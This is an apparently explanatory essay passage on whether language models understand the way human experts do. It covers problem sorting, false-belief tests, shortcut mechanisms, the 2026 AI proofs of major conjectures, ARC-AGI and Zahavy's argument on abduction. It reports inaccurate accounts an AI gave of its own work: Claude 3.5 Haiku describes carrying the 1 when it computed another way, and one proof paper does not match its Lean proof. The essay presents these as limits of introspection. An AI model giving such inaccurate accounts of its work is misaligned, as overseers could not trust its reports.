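In both cases, stored energy turns into energy of motion. A third problem, about how long the block takes to slide down a rough ramp, looks much more like the first, but physicists usually solve it by working out the forces and applying Newton's second law. A beginner may know all the formulas and still not see which problems belong together. She lacks the connections between them, and most philosophers think understanding consists of such connections.

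Glaser and Chi later summarised studies of experts in chess, medicine, physics and other fields, and reported that experts excel mainly in their own field. Experts also monitor their own work better than beginners do, and are more likely to notice a mistake or foresee that a problem will be hard.

Not every expert is a good judge of her own limits. In 2016, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, apparently because they didn't allow for how much they had forgotten. Weather forecasters are very good judges. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, but they also find out every day whether they were right.

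A test that keeps the surface details of a familiar problem but changes the principle that solves it would tell us more about a language model than asking it to sort the original 24 problems. The model's training text probably includes discussions of the study, so it could produce an expert's piles by repeating what it has read about how experts sort them.

Tomer Ullman did this in 2023 with a test of whether someone can track another person's false belief. In the usual version, a character can't see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often missed changes like this one. It was apparently responding to the kind of story, much as the undergraduates responded to the ramp.

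However, a later study that Keller and Eisenmann describe found that many of these errors occurred because the models had not worked out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors went away, so in those cases the models could apply the principle about beliefs once they had this fact. These were early models, and newer ones may not make such mistakes, but the two studies show that even a novice's error can have more than one explanation.

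### Many mechanisms and few principles

An expert who sorts problems by principle can handle many of them with a few ideas. She has good reason to look for what problems have in common, because she can't memorise thousands of solved ones. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have no comparable tendency to rely on a few general ideas. A large model has room for many mechanisms, and its training does little to limit how many it develops for the same task. They therefore compare a model to a huge, uneven committee in which a crude shortcut can outvote a general rule.

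Beckmann and Queloz think this weakens the trust that good performance would normally justify. Suppose a model answers half of all questions with a correct principle and half with a shortcut. On ordinary questions the shortcut is right 96% of the time, so the model scores 98%. On unusual questions the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, so the model scores 55%. A student who always uses the principle but slips on one question in fifty scores 98% on both kinds of question, so a test with only ordinary questions would not show the difference between her and the model.

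People, including experts, also rely on heuristics, and psychologists have documented dozens of them. An experienced doctor often recognises a disease because the patient resembles others she has seen, rather than by reasoning from physiology. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but answer that people can also notice when a heuristic is misleading and override it. They add that people try to explain more and more with fewer assumptions, and they quote Einstein, who said that science aims to cover the most facts with the fewest hypotheses.

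This answer compares scientific theories with the internal workings of networks. Einstein was describing theories, which scientists write down, argue about and simplify over many years. The evidence about language models comes from inside the networks, mostly while they produce a single token. A physicist's neurons may be as untidy as anything in Claude, but nobody has traced them in the same way. A model that writes out its reasoning can also state a principle, apply it and reject a first answer that conflicts with it. So the contrast between a parsimonious expert and an untidy model is less secure than Beckmann and Queloz suggest.

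Their point about trust still holds, though, because it doesn't depend on what experts' brains are like. When a person does well on a test such as the bar exam, we can infer other abilities because we know what else people with good scores can usually do. We know much less about what else a language model with a good score can do, and each new model may differ from the last.

### Knowing how and whether one knows

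A language model's explanation of how it reached a right answer is a poor guide to whether it used a principle or a shortcut, whereas asking a person is one way to find out. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned the position. People are more reliable when describing steps they took consciously. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 by adding 36 and 60 and then subtracting 1 can usually say so.

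Claude had not written out any steps, so its explanation is more like the shoppers' than like a mathematician's account of her working. A wrong explanation of this kind doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, but it means we can't check its understanding by asking how it got the answer, as we often do with people.

An expert's most useful self-knowledge is knowing whether she can answer a question at all. Models have some of this ability. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about a person, and that features for familiar names switch this refusal off. When the researchers activated those features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model said that he played chess. The mechanism tracks whether a name is familiar, which isn't quite the same as whether the model knows the answer, so it is likely to fail with people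 whose names occur often in text but about whom the model has learned little. Beckmann and Queloz describe self-monitoring features generally as scattered, isolated checks.

### Two proofs from 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test these contrasts, because in 2026 AI began to solve problems that had defeated the best human experts.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It states, roughly, that when waves pile up and become very intense at one point, that intensity can't last. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

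In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, the determinant and the permanent each have more than six billion terms. Gaussian elimination uses the minus signs in the determinant to compute it with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. For a table with n rows, no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰.

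Neither a lookup table nor lucky guessing could have produced these proofs. They were not in any text, and VP ≠ VNP is about every possible way to calculate the permanent, including ways nobody has thought of, so trying them one by one would never settle it. Guessing can work when the goal is to refute a general claim, because a single counterexample is enough and one can keep guessing until one turns up. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that in August the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out how many of AI's famous results were counterexamples, but added that language models can also prove difficult statements.

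These two proofs are not exceptional. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. Only 78 of them, or 21%, were counterexamples. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which is far too little to search through all possible arguments.

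These results challenge the claim that models know a lot but don't think deeply. In June, after an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, Ars Technica (2026) observed that the model had combined known ideas from several fields without introducing a new technique. The article concluded that AI had broader knowledge than any human, while people could think more deeply about one problem and ask more interesting questions, though it warned that this might not last. By November, the claim about depth was much harder to defend, but the claim about questions was less affected because people had posed both of the problems described above.

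The proofs are also relevant to parsimony. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results use one framework, based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise tables of numbers to more dimensions. This matches Beckmann and Queloz's view that a mature understanding covers many problems with one set of ideas.

They could reply that this unity is in the proofs, and that the mechanisms that produced them may still be a mixture. Shortcuts might suggest many possible steps, of which the model keeps the few that work. That may be so, but human mathematicians also have plenty of bad ideas before they find a good one. If a messy process can reliably lead to a unified theory, then internal messiness is a weaker objection to expert understanding than it first seemed. The trust problem is also different here, because Lean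 checks the argument itself, so nobody has to infer its soundness from the model's past successes.

### Whose understanding?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to what AI companies were doing. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

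They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until they were clear enough to go in a textbook. A company that treats the solution itself as the goal can get it without the new ideas or the years of work on them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports.

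This resembles the argument that exams designed for people may not work for language models. In both cases, a result that is good evidence of understanding from a person may not be good evidence from a machine. But the declaration is mainly about human understanding. It doesn't claim that models fail to understand their proofs, and a proof that taught people nothing would not show that the model failed to understand it.

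At first the AI proofs taught people very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) is about an earlier result, OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. James Maynard of Oxford, another signatory, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after a serious rewrite. When OpenAI released the local smoothing proof, it described its manuscripts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed its computer checks before any human mathematician had checked it.

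So for a while, at least, no person had an expert's understanding of these proofs. The models may still have had it, since an expert who writes badly can understand her subject, and the difficulty of the Navier–Stokes paper depends partly on its readers. We would usually test this by asking the author to pick out the key idea, explain why the other steps are there (which Poincaré thought most people want to know), and use the idea on another problem. The November results share a framework, which is some evidence that the models can use an idea on another problem.

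A detail of the Navier–Stokes case suggests some caution about the first two. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, which would hardly suggest a lack of understanding. But it would be a mistake to read the paper as an explanation of the Lean proof, just as it would be to read Claude's description of carrying the 1 as an explanation of how it got 95.

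On an ability-based account, a system that can prove VP ≠ VNP has much of an expert's understanding of that problem. It would be odd to grant that understanding to a graduate student who can only follow the proof but deny it to the system. On a model-based account, we can't yet tell whether the system has it, because finding out how the system represents the problem is much harder than checking its proof. OpenAI has published little about how its models reach their results. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the 372 October results came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts.

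Mathematicians also disagree about how much this matters. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that some mathematicians see understanding as a means to solving problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that experts have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. If so, human expertise is also partial. But each part of that classification had a human author who could explain it, which was not true of the new proofs when they appeared.

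Gowers agrees with the declaration that one can learn a lot from a problem without solving it, and illustrates this from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, and looked at the differences between successive cubes, then at the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He discovered that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive nth powers always ends in a row of the same number, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. A language model's weights don't change while it works on a problem, so three hours of failed attempts have no lasting effect on it unless someone saves its notes or uses them in later training.

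### Learning a new rule after training

A model that can't keep what it learns might still be able to find a new principle when a task requires one. Beckmann and Queloz call this fluid understanding, in contrast to the crystallized understanding of a rule that training has fixed in the weights. The main test for it is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one kind of puzzle, every blue square falls until it lands on a red one. A blue square that starts in the top row, with a red square below it in the fifth, ends up in the fourth. Puzzles differ in their rules, so memorising the answers to old ones helps little.

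Beckmann and Queloz write that people find these puzzles intuitive, while language models usually have a harder time. That was true of early models, but it quickly became outdated. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. The leading models scored only a few per cent on the second version when it appeared in March 2025. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it, compared with an average of about 60% for the people who had tried it. A third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, and the models again started close to zero. Given how scores rose on the first two versions, a low starting score is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

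Some of this progress may be crystallized understanding. Before the test, OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on some of the public puzzles, and practising on many such puzzles teaches a model which kinds of rule to expect. But people also bring a lot of experience to the test, including experience of things falling. A model that proposes a rule, tries it on the examples and rejects it when it fails is doing much of what fluid understanding requires. The clearest remaining difference is that a person who discovers a rule, unlike the model, can remember it the next day.

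### Inventing new axioms

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sets a much higher standard in his paper "LLMs can't jump". The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument, which distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models can do the first two, as well as ordinary abduction, such as a doctor choosing among known diseases. He denies that they can invent a cause that nobody yet has the words to describe.

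Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He thinks a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. Models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory made hardly any errors. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system trained only to reduce errors would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall and realised that she would not notice gravity. Zahavy concludes that such ideas require physical experience, or at least a simulated world in which a system can try things out, such as cutting the cable of a lift.

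The history supports this argument less than it seems to. Einstein was also dissatisfied with Newton's theory because it has gravity act instantly at any distance, while his own special relativity, published in 1905, says that no influence can travel faster than light. One can find this contradiction by reading the two theories, without new data or a body. Einstein's thought experiment is also easy to describe in words, and he never fell in a lift, so it's not clear that experience of falling contributed anything that a description could not.

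The proofs of 2026 are consistent with Zahavy's view, because they are deductions and people had chosen what to prove. But if the models developed the tensor framework themselves, the limit he describes looks less permanent. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is joining Google DeepMind, expects AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, according to Plus Magazine. A good definition would be closer than a proof to what Zahavy has in mind, but it would still fall short of a new account of space and time.

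Even if Zahavy is right, his argument is about discovery, not understanding. Almost no physicist has invented an axiom, but thousands understand general relativity very well. If a language model could derive the theory from its assumptions, explain it and apply it to new cases, it would match most experts on this subject.

### Lookup table, language model and expert

A language model has far broader knowledge than any expert, so it is not halfway between a lookup table and an expert in every respect. How it compares in other ways depends heavily on the task.

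| | Lookup table | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Only the inputs on its list | More subjects than any person | One or a few fields |
| Depth | None, because nothing connects the entries | General rules for some tasks and shortcuts for others; in mathematics, enough to prove major conjectures | A few principles that cover many cases |
| Accuracy | As good as its entries, with no answer for anything else | Often high, but success on ordinary questions is a poor guide to unusual ones | High within the field, with most errors in hard cases |
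| Coherence | Only what its makers put in | Uneven; a model may state a rule and then break it, though written reasoning often helps | Usually good, and the expert can repair a contradiction once she notices it |
| Transfer | None | Wide, but less reliable when a familiar-looking problem needs a different principle; new discoveries don't change its weights | Good within the field and limited outside it; the expert keeps what she learns |
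| Self-knowledge | None | Some signals of what it knows, but an unreliable account of how it gets its answers | Good where feedback is regular; better about conscious steps than unconscious ones |
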